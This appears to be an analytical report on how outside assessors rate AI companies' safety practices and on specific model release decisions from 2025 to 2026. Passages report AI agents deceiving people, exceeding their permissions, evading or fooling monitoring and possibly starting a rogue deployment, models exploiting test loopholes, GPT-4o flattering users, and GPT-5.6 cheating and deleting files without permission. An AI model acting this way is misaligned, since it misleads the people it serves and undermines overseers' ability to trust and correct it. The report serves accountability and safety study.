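Gallagher's three cases show that a company can interpret its own rules in its own favour when it releases a model. xAI's conduct also fell short of a promise it had not withdrawn, which a comparison of the frameworks' texts alone would have missed. The cases can't establish the consistent pattern Gallagher sees, in which companies fail to keep commitments that conflict with shipping a model. They were chosen because something seemed to go wrong, so they leave out the releases for which the companies followed their rules. None of the three companies cited competition, and Gallagher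 presents no internal evidence that it drove the decisions.

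## How outside assessors rate the companies' safety practice

Outside assessors use two main methods. Some score a company against a list of questions, using what it has published. Others get the company's permission to examine models and records that the public can't see. Assessors can score any company from its publications, even one that refuses to cooperate, but they have to take most of its statements on trust. Inside access lets them check more of those statements, but only at companies that grant it.

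### Promises to the White House

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House on safety, security and public trust. Nine more signed later. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) looked at what all 16 had disclosed by the end of 2024 about keeping these promises.

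The assessors turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company has a programme for detecting insider threats. A company earned a point only if its own documents showed that it met the indicator. The average score was 52%. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each scored 83%, while Apple, which signed a year after the first group, scored 13%. Companies scored lowest on the commitment to protect model weights from theft, with an average of 17% and eleven companies at zero.

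A company that said nothing scored the same as one that did nothing, so the scores don't show that 11 companies left their models unprotected. Only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, required companies to publish anything, and a detailed account of a company's defences could help a thief. Wang and colleagues argue that scoring silence as inaction is still fair, because the companies made their promises in public, said they supported transparency, and could raise their scores by disclosing more. Each security indicator had been met by at least one company, so the others could probably have said more without much danger.

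Suppose that six of ten companies have a programme for insider threats, but only three disclose it. Under this rule, the average score would be 30%, although 60% of the companies have the programme. The score accurately reflects what companies have made public, but not how secure they are.

Other rules raised the companies' scores. Firms that produce no audio or images automatically earned points for watermarking, which helped lift that commitment's average to 92%. Without the four watermarking indicators, the overall average falls from 52% to 46%. Wang and colleagues also gave credit for a helpful step even if the company also did something that undermined it. Meta, for example, earned the child-protection point for its partnerships with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platform prevents the detection of child exploitation.

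The commitments were vaguely worded, so scoring companies against them took a lot of judgement. Two of the researchers independently scored each of the 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 76% of them and settled the rest in discussion with their co-authors. The researchers didn't compare the companies' conduct before and after July 2023, so a high score doesn't show that a company did anything because of its commitments.

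### The AI Safety Index

The best-known current scorecard, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), assesses nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains, which range from present harms to plans for controlling AI more capable than people. The institute's staff collected evidence up to June 3, 2026 from company documents, news reports, outside tests and a survey that five of the companies answered. Seven reviewers then graded the companies, each in the domains they knew best, and could weight the indicators within a domain however they liked. The institute averaged their grades for each domain, then averaged the six domain scores to get an overall score.

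Anthropic came first with a C+ and 2.66 points on a scale where an A is worth 4. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

The Index draws on news reports and outside tests, so companies can't influence it through publicity as easily as they can influence the White House scores. For example, xAI failed the domain on current harms partly because of reports that people had used its Grok chatbot to make sexual images of others, including minors. But the institute says it can't verify individual company claims and has to assume official reports are truthful. It also acknowledges that poor transparency is hard to distinguish from poor practice.

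The reviewers found weaknesses even among the leaders. No company had run a controlled trial of how much its flagship model could help people cause harm, and almost none had obtained a truly independent review of its safety tests. OpenAI disclosed that outside testing finished only after a period of broad internal use. The other eight companies didn't explain how their outside tests related to internal use, so they may have done better or worse.

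One reviewer wrote that Anthropic had "no independent audit and minimal external footprint". The claim about audits is defensible, but "minimal external footprint" is hard to reconcile with the public record. According to METR's *Updates*, a dated list of its publications, METR had by then reviewed three of Anthropic's risk documents and tested the company's internal monitoring. The reviewer may have meant only outside tests of the flagship model before its release.

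The highest overall grade, a C+, also depends on how the institute combined the domains. Plans for controlling far more capable AI count for a sixth of the score, and no company got more than a D+ for them. Without that domain, Anthropic's average would be between 2.85 and 2.93, a B−. Someone who thinks loss of control is the main danger would give the domain more weight, which would lower every leading company's grade.

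Cumming (2025), in *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*, quotes one of the reviewers, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, as asking for proof that a company can keep the yearly risk of losing control of AI to one in a hundred million, a figure he takes from the requirements for nuclear reactors. This standard is so strict that a company could improve a great deal and still fail to meet it.

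### Whether the grades show a decline

The institute published the previous edition of the Index in December 2025. The table compares the two editions. Its last column gives the smallest change in score that would explain the change in letter grade, assuming the grade boundaries stayed the same.

| Company | Winter 2025 | July 2026 | July 2026 score | Smallest change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | 2.66 | none |
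| OpenAI | C+ | C | 2.28 | −0.02 |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | 2.01 | none |
| Meta | D | D+ | 1.32 | +0.03 |
| Z.ai | D | D− | 0.88 | −0.12 |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | D− | 0.87 | none |
| xAI | D | F | 0.65 | −0.35 |
| DeepSeek | D | F | 0.47 | −0.53 |
| Mistral | not graded | F | 0.33 | not applicable |

OpenAI's lower letter grade is very weak evidence of worse conduct. If all seven reviewers graded a domain and one of them lowered OpenAI's grade in that domain by a full letter, its overall score would fall by 1/7 × 1/6, or about 0.024 points, which could be the entire difference between a C+ and a C. The institute's own report lists OpenAI's score of 2.28 as a C in its table and a C+ in its text.

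The grading also changed between the editions. The institute kept 35 indicators and added two, on serious incidents and military use, both in the current harms domain. A new reviewer, Robert Trager, joined the panel, and the survey asked in more detail about companies' ties to their outside testers. Reviewers also received a summary of new state laws to compare with the companies' practices, though the institute told them not to use it as a marking scheme. Each of these changes could lower a company's grade even if its practices stayed the same.

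xAI's fall is too large for a single reviewer or indicator to explain. The company declined to answer the survey for the first time since the Index began, and answering it is one of the ten indicators in the domain on information sharing. If all ten counted equally, going from full marks to none on that indicator would cost at most 0.07 points overall. Its silence may have cost it more elsewhere by leaving reviewers with less evidence. Even so, the reports about Grok's images are evidence of conduct and don't depend on how talkative the company was.

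DeepSeek lost more points than xAI, but the institute describes no comparable change in DeepSeek's practices. The reviewers mostly mention missing documents, poor results on safety tests and a lack of evidence that DeepSeek takes extreme risks seriously. They may have become less patient with a company that publishes little, and they may also have judged the same practices less adequate as models grew more capable.

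Meta's improvement more clearly reflects what it did. It published a more detailed safety framework and, according to the reviewers, did more internal and external testing. But Meta was one of the four companies the reviewers criticised for weakening pause commitments. An overall grade combines promises with practice, so it can rise even when a company weakens one of its most important promises.

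The Index is therefore more useful for comparing companies than for measuring change over half a year. To test for a decline, the institute could have the same reviewers grade the evidence from both editions without telling them which edition it came from. The institute keeps individual reviewers' grades confidential, so outsiders cannot work out how much the change in the panel affected the results.

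The retreat from pause commitments is better evidence of change, and it doesn't depend on the grades, because anyone can compare the old and new wording of the frameworks. The reviewers also argue that conditions tied to competitors' behaviour encourage a race to the bottom, which is a reasonable reading of what the frameworks permit. But the panel reviewed documents and didn't investigate how the companies made their decisions, so it offers no independent evidence that competition caused the retreat.

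### An assessor with a cause

The Future of Life Institute also campaigns on AI policy. In October 2025 it organised a public statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it is safe. In February 2026 it launched a multimillion-dollar advertising campaign for AI regulation. It says it wants the Index to create "reputational pressure" on companies.

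The institute's views affect what the Index measures. One indicator asks whether a company endorsed the institute's statement on superintelligence, so a company can lose marks for disagreeing with the institute about policy. Like the indicator for answering the survey, this one would be worth at most 0.07 points if the indicators in its domain counted equally. That could change a letter grade in a close case, but it couldn't bring xAI's score close to Anthropic's.

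The panel includes university researchers as well as advocates, such as Sneha Revanur, who founded the campaign group Encode. The institute chose the indicators and gathered the evidence, then left the grading to the panel. It published the evidence, so a company or critic can point to a specific mistake. The institute's campaigning is a good reason to be cautious about broad verdicts such as "entirely inadequate", but it matters little for findings that readers can check themselves.

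The similarity between SaferAI's ranking and the Index's is weak evidence that either is right, because the two assessments are not independent. SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates companies' risk management, supplied the indicators and much of the evidence for the Index's domain on safety frameworks. In July 2025 SaferAI gave Anthropic 35%, OpenAI 33%, Meta 22%, Google DeepMind 20% and xAI 18%. A year later the Index's reviewers ranked the five companies in the same order, except that they placed Google DeepMind above Meta.

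The level of a grade can also be arbitrary. SaferAI's 35% for Anthropic sounds like a failure, while the Index's B− for the company's safety framework sounds respectable. Anthropic's framework changed in the year between the two ratings, but much of the difference comes from their scales.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford helped to start, scores developers only on how much they disclose. Its 100 indicators cover matters such as training data, computing power and the effects of their models. The average score in the December 2025 edition was about 40 out of 100, down from 58 the year before, but the indicators were also revised and some became stricter. IBM came first with 95, while Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were in the middle and xAI was near the bottom.

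The scorecards consistently rate xAI low on disclosure, but they rank different companies first. IBM scored only 53% in the White House study, 30 percentage points behind OpenAI. A company can be open about its training data but disclose little about dangerous capabilities, or test carefully for those capabilities but keep its data secret. Transparency and safety are therefore different measures, though a scorer who relies on public documents will find it hard to separate them.

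### Looking inside four companies

METR, the nonprofit that helped to design the first safety frameworks, has had the deepest published access to frontier developers. It is funded mainly by donations, takes no money from AI companies, and refuses donations from frontier developers' employees. However, it uses a significant amount of free access to the companies' models, so it depends on their cooperation.

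METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed whether AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a *rogue deployment*, meaning a group of agents that runs without human knowledge or permission. Each company gave METR its most capable internal model, including the model's unedited written reasoning. They also shared private information about how they used and monitored AI and how fast it was improving.

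METR organised the evidence as a detective might, by means, motive and opportunity. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) summarises what it found:

- *Means.* Where progress was easy to check, agents completed software projects that would take experts days or weeks. They were much weaker at strategy and stealth.
- *Motive.* Agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or exceeded their permissions in order to finish, or to look as if they had. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no case in which agents did anything egregious to gain lasting power.
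- *Opportunity.* The companies' monitoring caught many instances of harmful behaviour, but its quality varied, and it was possible to disable or fool it.

METR concluded that agents could plausibly have started a small rogue deployment, but couldn't have kept it going against a serious effort to shut it down. It expected the danger to grow substantially within months.

No scorer could have reached this conclusion from public documents, because it rests on unreleased models and on what the companies' monitoring had caught. But it describes only the level of one risk at one time. METR had no earlier assessment of the same kind, so the report can't show whether the companies had become more or less careful. METR also avoided inviting comparisons between the companies. It planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026, which would give a first indication of the trend.

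The companies couldn't block the report as a whole, which METR considered a meaningful improvement on earlier arrangements. But they decided which of their private information METR could publish. METR mentioned a redaction only if it thought the missing material was highly relevant to its conclusions. Any company could also have withdrawn silently before approving the use of its information.

Because companies could leave silently, readers can't tell why xAI is missing from the report. METR may not have invited it, or xAI may have refused, or joined and then left. If companies with worse results are more likely to leave, those that remain will look better than the industry as a whole.

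METR acknowledges that it needs good relations with the companies and that it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. Leaving out weak claims is good practice, but an assessor that wants to be invited back may start to demand stronger evidence for criticism than for praise. METR stands by its conclusions, and its openness about the omissions makes those conclusions easier to trust, but readers can't see what it left out.

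### A conclusion without enough support

METR has also reviewed individual company documents. In a February 2026 report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and its less capable models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research, including AI research. METR published two versions of a review in May. In the original version, it concluded that Anthropic's report did not adequately support this claim.

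Opus 4.6 did so well on most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous work that the tests could no longer rule out dangerous ability. The company relied instead on a survey of 16 employees. Its key question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. The updated version of METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) describes several problems with the survey.

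The most reassuring answer the survey offered was that this was unlikely, meaning a chance below 50%. The result would have been the same whether all 16 employees privately put the chance at 45% or at 1%, so a survey like this can't establish that a risk is very low.

The wording of Anthropic's employee survey also leaned towards a reassuring answer. The survey was introduced as a main input for "ruling out or in" the company's next safety level, and it included a table of questions about abilities "that we don't expect to see". Five employees at first gave a less reassuring answer. Anthropic contacted those five, but not the employees whose answers suggested lower risk. It then reported that none of the 16 respondents thought the model met the threshold, although one of the five had never directly answered that question. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had put strong pressure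 on the five, but it saw only summaries of the conversations.

METR also objected to the argument. Anthropic had considered whether AI could do all the work of research, but METR said that AI could speed up progress dramatically by running every experiment while people still chose the direction, and that this might create many of the same dangers.

Despite all this, METR agreed that the risk was very low. It relied on its own tests and on months of public use of Opus 4.6 without any credible report that the model had automated a dangerous field of research. That public use was useful evidence, but Anthropic could not have had it when deciding to release the model.

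Anthropic used the survey as part of its case that Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold that the company removed later that month. Holden Karnofsky described pressure to declare that models lacked dangerous capabilities, which could explain the survey's flaws. Such flaws are also common in hastily designed surveys, and METR didn't try to find out which explanation was right. If pressure was the cause, it could have come from the prospect of a pause under the old policy as much as from competition with rivals.

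Anthropic could have vetoed the whole review under its agreement with METR, but it allowed publication and redacted nothing. METR was free to say throughout that a review was under way, so a veto would have been noticeable. Anthropic also agreed to correct its account of the survey, a small example of outside criticism changing what a company tells the public. METR published its original review alongside the updated one.

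### More access, less to publish

METR's terms improved during 2026. On October 15, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team had begun to receive access similar to an employee's. According to Akinai's Japanese article *Anthropic gives six METR evaluators employee-like access* (2026), the team has six members and can use internal tools and systems almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk team. Anthropic cannot veto METR's publication of its risk analysis.

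Anthropic can still remove confidential information from METR's reports. The *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR published its main conclusions but reported that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR now has the right to say when a company has redacted something and whether METR's findings depend on the redacted material.

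Deeper access for assessors can therefore leave the public with less evidence to judge for itself. In the spring, Anthropic redacted nothing from METR's review, but METR was working mostly from a staff survey and a limited set of private documents. By the autumn, METR was better informed but could publish a smaller share of what mattered, so the public has to take more on trust.

Anthropic said that the redactions covered information that could speed up other developers. Withholding it protects Anthropic's business from competition. It may also make everyone safer, if publishing it would help less careful rivals move faster. Either reason would lead to the same redactions, so readers can't tell from them which one mattered more.

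An assessor who reads the private documents can at least check how fairly the public ones represent them. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic wrote in the public version that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". Its central estimate in the private version was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that the true figure might plausibly exceed two. The public statement was accurate as a best guess, but gave little indication that the estimate was so close to two or that the true figure might be higher.

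That mattered because a factor of two was close to Anthropic's warning threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low. METR also found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

So far the company has decided when most of this scrutiny happens. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust can also demand an outside review. Mowshowitz points out that the Trust did not do so for the August report, and recommends that it do so next time. METR reviewed parts of that report under its own arrangement with the company, but management would find it harder to cancel a review that the Trust had ordered.

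Giving assessors inside access also creates security risks. METR had two security incidents in 2026, in which attackers stole a key for using public AI models and later probed its systems for weaknesses. METR believes the attackers reached no sensitive information. But each organisation that holds a developer's secrets is another target for thieves, so companies have a legitimate reason to limit how many they let in.

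Access also doesn't settle what counts as safe. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* explains that METR has never claimed to audit companies or provide meaningful oversight. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was giving her own views, argues that talk of auditing is premature. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), she writes that companies seldom make structured claims about risk that an outsider could cleanly verify or disprove. There is also no settled way to measure whether a powerful model might try to escape human control. AI assessors therefore have to help invent the rules during an inspection, without the agreed rules that an accountant uses to check a company's books.

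### What each method can find

The table compares the two most ambitious assessments of 2026.

| | AI Safety Index (July) | Frontier Risk Report (May) |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | Nine, whether or not they cooperated | Four that agreed to take part |
| Main evidence | Company documents, news reports, outside tests, a survey | Unreleased models and private information, as well as public evidence |
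| Subject | Safety practice in six broad domains | Whether internal AI agents could escape control |
| Company's influence | It chooses what to disclose and whether to answer the survey | It could leave silently and withhold private information |
| Comparison of companies | Grades and ranks them | Avoids comparing them |

A scorecard works well for judging what a company does in public, such as weakening a promise or lobbying against a law. It is also the only one of the two methods that covers companies with no interest in outside scrutiny. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral all failed the Index and are missing from METR's report. If assessors examined only willing companies, the public would learn most about the firms that already disclose the most.

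Inside access is better for finding practices that don't work as a company describes them. In its February report, Anthropic disclosed that 16 employees had answered a survey, but not that the lowest answer they could choose covered everything from 0% to 50%. In October METR also reported gaps in OpenAI's internal monitoring of its AI agents. A scorer relying on published information would have given a company credit for having a survey or a monitoring system, unless the company had published the flaws.

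Both methods can miss a problem that the company hasn't noticed. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about the document of the same name, describes an eleven-month gap in the company's classifiers, the filters that screen for dangerous uses. Anthropic disclosed the gap in August and judged that the risk from known chemical and biological weapons had been higher than it had thought. By then the Index's reviewers had finished grading and had ranked Anthropic first. The disclosure may raise Anthropic's next grade for sharing information, and the gap may lower its grade for safety.

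The Index's reviewers think Anthropic's safety practice is the best of nine companies, but that the group as a whole is poor. METR thinks one of Anthropic's most important arguments was badly supported. These views are compatible, because a company can rank first without having good enough evidence. Neither assessor had access to safety teams' budgets or to the meetings in which executives set release dates. To find out whether a rival's launch shortened a test, someone would have to compare the test's original schedule with what the company did.

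## How models have been tested and released

Developers seldom publish their original testing schedules, so outsiders have to reconstruct release decisions from leaks, system cards and the companies' later explanations. Some decisions are documented well enough to examine what the company knew beforehand, how it tested the model, what its rivals were doing, who decided, and what happened next.

### From months to days

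In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had sharply cut the time for safety tests. According to the summary in The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*, testers had six months to examine GPT-4 but only days for o3, a newer and more capable model. People involved in the testing complained that it was less thorough and short of resources. They said OpenAI wanted to release models faster to keep pace with Meta, Google and xAI.

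This is unusually direct testimony that competition shortened a safety test, but the people who gave it were anonymous. Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025) relays the same *Financial Times* report, so it adds no independent support. OpenAI pointed to its use of automated tests, and if these do the same work faster, a shorter testing period need not mean less testing. Johannes Heidecke, who leads OpenAI's safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

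Automation does less to address the limits METR reported in its own test of o3 for OpenAI. METR said it had tested the model "in a relatively short time" and with only simple tools, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*. It expected that more effort would have drawn better performance from the model. A rushed test of this kind tends to make a model look less capable than it is, and so further from a capability threshold.

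OpenAI had committed to misuse tests in which a model is *fine-tuned*, or given extra training, in a dangerous subject to see how much harm a determined user could do with it. The *Financial Times* also found that the company had run these tests only on older, less capable models. In some cases, testers examined *checkpoints*, which are intermediate versions of a model still in development. A former technical employee called this bad practice, while OpenAI said the checkpoints were almost identical to the final models.

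OpenAI's testing may have improved since then. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute's reviewers ranked it first of nine companies for risk assessment, citing its broad set of tests and varied outside testers, though they gave it only a C+. But Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often recognise when they are being tested and exploit loopholes in the tests, so a week of testing gives less assurance than it once did.

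### How users' approval misled OpenAI

In April 2025, OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o that flattered users, although most of its many test results before the release had looked good. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains why the tests did not catch the flattery.

During post-training, OpenAI scores a model's answers using several *reward signals*, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting *sycophancy*, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

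Before the launch, OpenAI ran an *A/B test*, in which a small group of users tries the new version and the company compares their ratings, direct preferences and patterns of use with those of other users. The users seemed to like the update. OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy, although its staff had been discussing the risk for some time, and the safety tests that could block a launch mostly covered harm by malicious users. The only warning came from expert testers who were uneasy about the update, and OpenAI overrode them.

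The A/B test was a poor check because it measured much the same thing that the new signal rewarded. Users will probably approve of a model trained to win their approval, whether it has become more helpful or merely more flattering, so OpenAI could learn little from their good ratings about which had happened.

OpenAI finished releasing the update on a Friday and could see by Sunday that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, so the update reached many people in those few days.

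OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to block future launches over problems with a model's behaviour, even when A/B tests look good. Under that rule, the testers' doubts could have stopped the April update. OpenAI still decides which doubts are serious enough to block a launch, but it tightened its process after a failure without a law requiring it to.

### Missing and late system cards

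A missing system card is stronger evidence of a lack of openness than of a lack of testing. In 2025 Google, OpenAI and xAI each released a model without a system card, for different reasons.

Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available to everyone on March 25, 2025, without a model card, the document in which developers describe a model and its safety testing. The company said the model beat competitors' models by "meaningful margins". Nine days later, Google's head of product for Gemini defended the missing card by calling the release "experimental", according to a timeline by PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a halt to AI development. Google published a six-page card about three weeks after the launch and a longer report in late June.

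*British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'* (Nolan, 2025) reports that 60 lawmakers signed an open letter about the delay, accusing Google of breaking its promise at the Seoul summit to report publicly on its models' capabilities and risks. Google replied in a statement that it was keeping its commitments and that outside testers, including the UK AI Security Institute, had examined Gemini 2.5. The statement did not include the dates of these tests. The lawmakers also asked Google to define deployment as the moment when the public can use a model. This definition is sensible because a model that anyone can use is equally dangerous whether or not the company calls it experimental.

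OpenAI had a better excuse for publishing no safety report on GPT-4.1. It said GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model, since OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini did better on many tests. The companies' promise to the White House in 2023 covered only major releases more powerful than existing models. A weaker model from the same company usually adds little danger if the company has properly tested the stronger one.

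xAI gave no reason for releasing Grok 4 without a card in July 2025. In Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports*, Dan Hendrycks, who advises xAI on safety, denied that the company had done no safety testing. He said that it had tested the model for dangerous capabilities, but he gave no results. Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at rival Anthropic, called the lack of a report "reckless". After the launch, users found that Grok 4 sometimes looked up Musk's opinions before answering political questions, and xAI changed the model's instructions to stop it. The company published its first model card and a safety framework that August. AI Lab Watch, in *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, called the card disappointing and the framework much worse.

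SpaceXAI launched Grok 4.5 on July 8, 2026, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). By then, California's SB 53 required a report with each new frontier model and allowed no delay. SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026) is dated July 14, six days after the launch, whereas xAI's earlier delay had lasted weeks. The Midas Project argued that the company may have broken the law, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #77*.

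The six-day gap mattered because customers began using Grok 4.5 without a card showing two test results that SpaceXAI knew. With its usual safeguards off, the model scored 80.4% on a test of exploiting known software flaws, compared with 73.7% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. With safeguards on, it complied with only 0.73% of the forbidden requests in a test that used many kinds of jailbreak. SpaceXAI also writes that the card's main purpose is to show where the model is most useful, which makes it partly a sales document.

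The Midas Project had earlier accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 with GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI said its extra safeguards applied only to models able to work independently for long periods. The group replied that a less advanced OpenAI model already led the public rankings for such work, and that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rule before the release (Fortune, 2026). Both accusations come from campaigners and are not legal findings.

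### The model Anthropic held back

While training Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic saw early signs that the model would be unusually capable, so it held a 24-hour safety review before letting staff use an early version widely. The review was meant to make sure the model would not damage the company's own systems. Anthropic says in the model's system card that this was the first time it had arranged such a review. The model passed and went into internal use on February 24, 2026, the same day Anthropic replaced its Responsible Scaling Policy.

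Tests then showed that Mythos Preview could, without human help, find and exploit *zero-day vulnerabilities* (flaws unknown to a program's makers) in major operating systems and browsers. The Future of Life Institute reports that the model found thousands, and that some runs cost less than $50. In April Anthropic decided not to sell the model to the public. It gave access to a small number of partners through a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could find and fix flaws before attackers exploited them. In *Claude Mythos*, Mowshowitz compares this with OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-2. He attributes OpenAI's decision to general caution, and argues that releasing Mythos would have caused chaos.

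Anthropic chose this restriction voluntarily, writing in the card that the decision did not stem from its Responsible Scaling Policy, under which it still judged catastrophic risk to be low. The company's written rules would have allowed it to release the model, so they don't fully show how cautious it will be. A company can also be less cautious than its rules, as xAI was when it breached its own honesty limit.

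What Anthropic gave up is harder to estimate. It lost about two months of public sales of its most capable model, but it could keep selling its older ones, and the announcement brought it a lot of attention. In Armstrong and colleagues' model of a race, the strongest team can take safety precautions in proportion to its lead. If Anthropic thought it was well ahead in April, it had relatively little to lose by waiting. The case is good evidence that a leading company will hold back a model when the danger is immediate and easy to demonstrate. It is weaker evidence of what the same company would do in a close race, or if its tests could not clearly show the danger.

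Anthropic also disclosed limits to its tests of Mythos Preview. Late in the process, it discovered oversights that could have led it to underestimate the model's abilities. The model did so well on many of the tests with objective scores that the company had to rely more on staff members' impressions and on noisy trends.

On June 9 Anthropic released a new model of the same class in two forms, described in a joint system card. Claude Fable 5, the public version, has safeguards that block high-risk work in fields such as biology and cybersecurity. When it blocks a question, the less powerful Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead. Anthropic lifted the relevant safeguards in Claude Mythos 5, which is for a few trusted partners. According to Semafor, Anthropic said that it had asked hackers to get around Fable 5's safeguards and that none had succeeded.

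Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) pointed out that less than three months earlier the company had considered no existing safeguards sufficient. Fortune (2026) added that the release came just over a week after Anthropic had confidentially filed to sell shares. A successful launch would have helped the share sale, but Anthropic would also have released the model once it had better safeguards if that was all it had been waiting for. The timing therefore does little to show which explanation is right. It would help more to know what standard Anthropic had set for the safeguards in April, and whether it changed that standard before June.

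### When the government stepped in

The Future of Life Institute reports that days after the launch, the US Commerce Department, citing national security, used export controls to make Anthropic suspend Fable 5. According to the Center for AI Safety, the government also had Anthropic restrict access to Mythos 5, and the company later released both models again. The interruption is evidence of government power, not of restraint by Anthropic, which had already decided that Fable 5 was safe to sell.

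The order doesn't prove that Anthropic had been careless, either. The administration was already fighting Anthropic in court over the company's refusal to accept the Pentagon's terms, so officials may have had more than one motive.

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 is a less clear case. At the government's request, OpenAI first limited the model to "trusted partners" so that officials could assess it, then released it to the public about two weeks later, on July 9. OpenAI agreed to the limit, but it had just seen what could happen to a company whose release worried the government.

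Outside testing before GPT-5.6's public release did some good. The UK AI Security Institute tested the safeguards on the model's hacking abilities and "within hours" found *universal jailbreaks*, methods that defeat a model's safeguards across many kinds of request. OpenAI says it dealt with them before July 9. The Center for AI Safety said other problems remained. METR said the model cheated more than any other public model it had assessed, and several users reported that the model had deleted files without permission. An OpenAI employee said such incidents were very rare and blamed unsafe settings.

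Government limits could reduce the pressure to hurry, because a company loses fewer customers by waiting if its rivals have to wait too. In June, however, the government acted on one company at a time. The Center for AI Safety mentions no similar limit on Grok 4.5 or Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, which came out in the same week as GPT-5.6 but were somewhat less capable.

### Precautions for open-weight models

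OpenAI could replace the flattering version of GPT-4o in about a day, and Anthropic could withdraw Fable 5, because both models ran on servers the companies controlled. A developer of open-weight models cannot replace or withdraw a model this way, so it must take its precautions before release.

One possible precaution is to remove material about cyberattacks from the training data. As a hypothetical example, suppose that a developer's last model scored 30% on a hacking test, and that its next one would score 90% without filtering and 80% with it. Filtering would reduce the gain from 60 points to 50, a loss of one sixth, and the new model would still be much better at hacking than the last one. Once the weights are public, anyone with enough skill and computing power can also train the model on the missing material.

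Filtering out a narrow kind of data may be one of the cheaper ways for a company to show restraint. If so, rivals can copy it more easily, but it is weaker evidence that the company would accept a large loss for safety.

### What the decisions reveal about competition

The table lists who made each decision and what evidence there is that rivals influenced it.

| Decision | Who decided | Evidence of rivals' influence |
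|---|---|---|
| Less time to test o3 | OpenAI | Anonymous insiders said the company wanted to keep pace |
| Release of the flattering GPT-4o | OpenAI | None in the company's account |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro released before its card | Google | Only that Google advertised a lead over competitors |
| GPT-4.1 released without a safety report | OpenAI | None in the company's explanation |
| Grok 4 released without a card | xAI | None |
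| Grok 4.5 released before its card | SpaceXAI | Only that it launched a day before GPT-5.6 |
| Mythos Preview restricted | Anthropic | None, though a lead may have made waiting cheaper |
| Fable 5 suspended and Mythos 5 restricted | US government | None; officials cited national security |
| GPT-5.6 limited at first | OpenAI, at the government's request | None |

Only the o3 case includes testimony that competition affected safety work. The lack of evidence in the other cases counts only slightly in the companies' favour, because a company that skipped a report to beat a rival would be unlikely to admit it. Developers facing similar competition behaved very differently. Anthropic held back a model for about two months in the same year that SpaceXAI released one six days before its card. Competition alone can't explain that difference, so the companies' leaders, their lead over rivals and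 the kind of danger involved must matter too.

### The releases that make no news

These decisions are a poor sample of how companies usually behave. Journalists write about scandals and dramatic refusals, and companies publicise their own restraint. A routine release with adequate tests and a model card published on time gets little coverage, and outsiders may never hear about a release that a company quietly cancels.

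A hypothetical example shows how misleading such a sample can be. Suppose that companies release 100 models in a year, of which 10 are badly rushed, 5 are unusually cautious and 85 are routine. The press covers 8 of the rushed releases, 4 of the cautious ones and 3 of the routine ones. Rushed releases then make up more than half of those that people read about, but only 10% of the total. If companies rush another 10 releases the following year and new watchdog groups uncover all of them, the number of known rushed releases rises by a quarter, even though the companies' conduct hasn't changed.

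Some less prominent releases are documented. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), dated April 7, covers malicious use, loss of control, and the model's abilities in weapons, hacking and manipulation. xAI therefore published safety results for at least one model between its two best-known failures to publish them on time. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year, but people mainly remember the one it had to withdraw.

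A record of every release would avoid this problem. It could list how long each company tested a model, how many days after the release it published the card, and which outsiders had access and for how long. Neither side in the debate appears to rely on such a record, and none of the scorecards discussed earlier provides one. The AI Safety Index comes closest, because it surveys companies about outside testing, but it turns the evidence into grades. There is therefore no sound basis for saying whether testing times across the industry have fallen.

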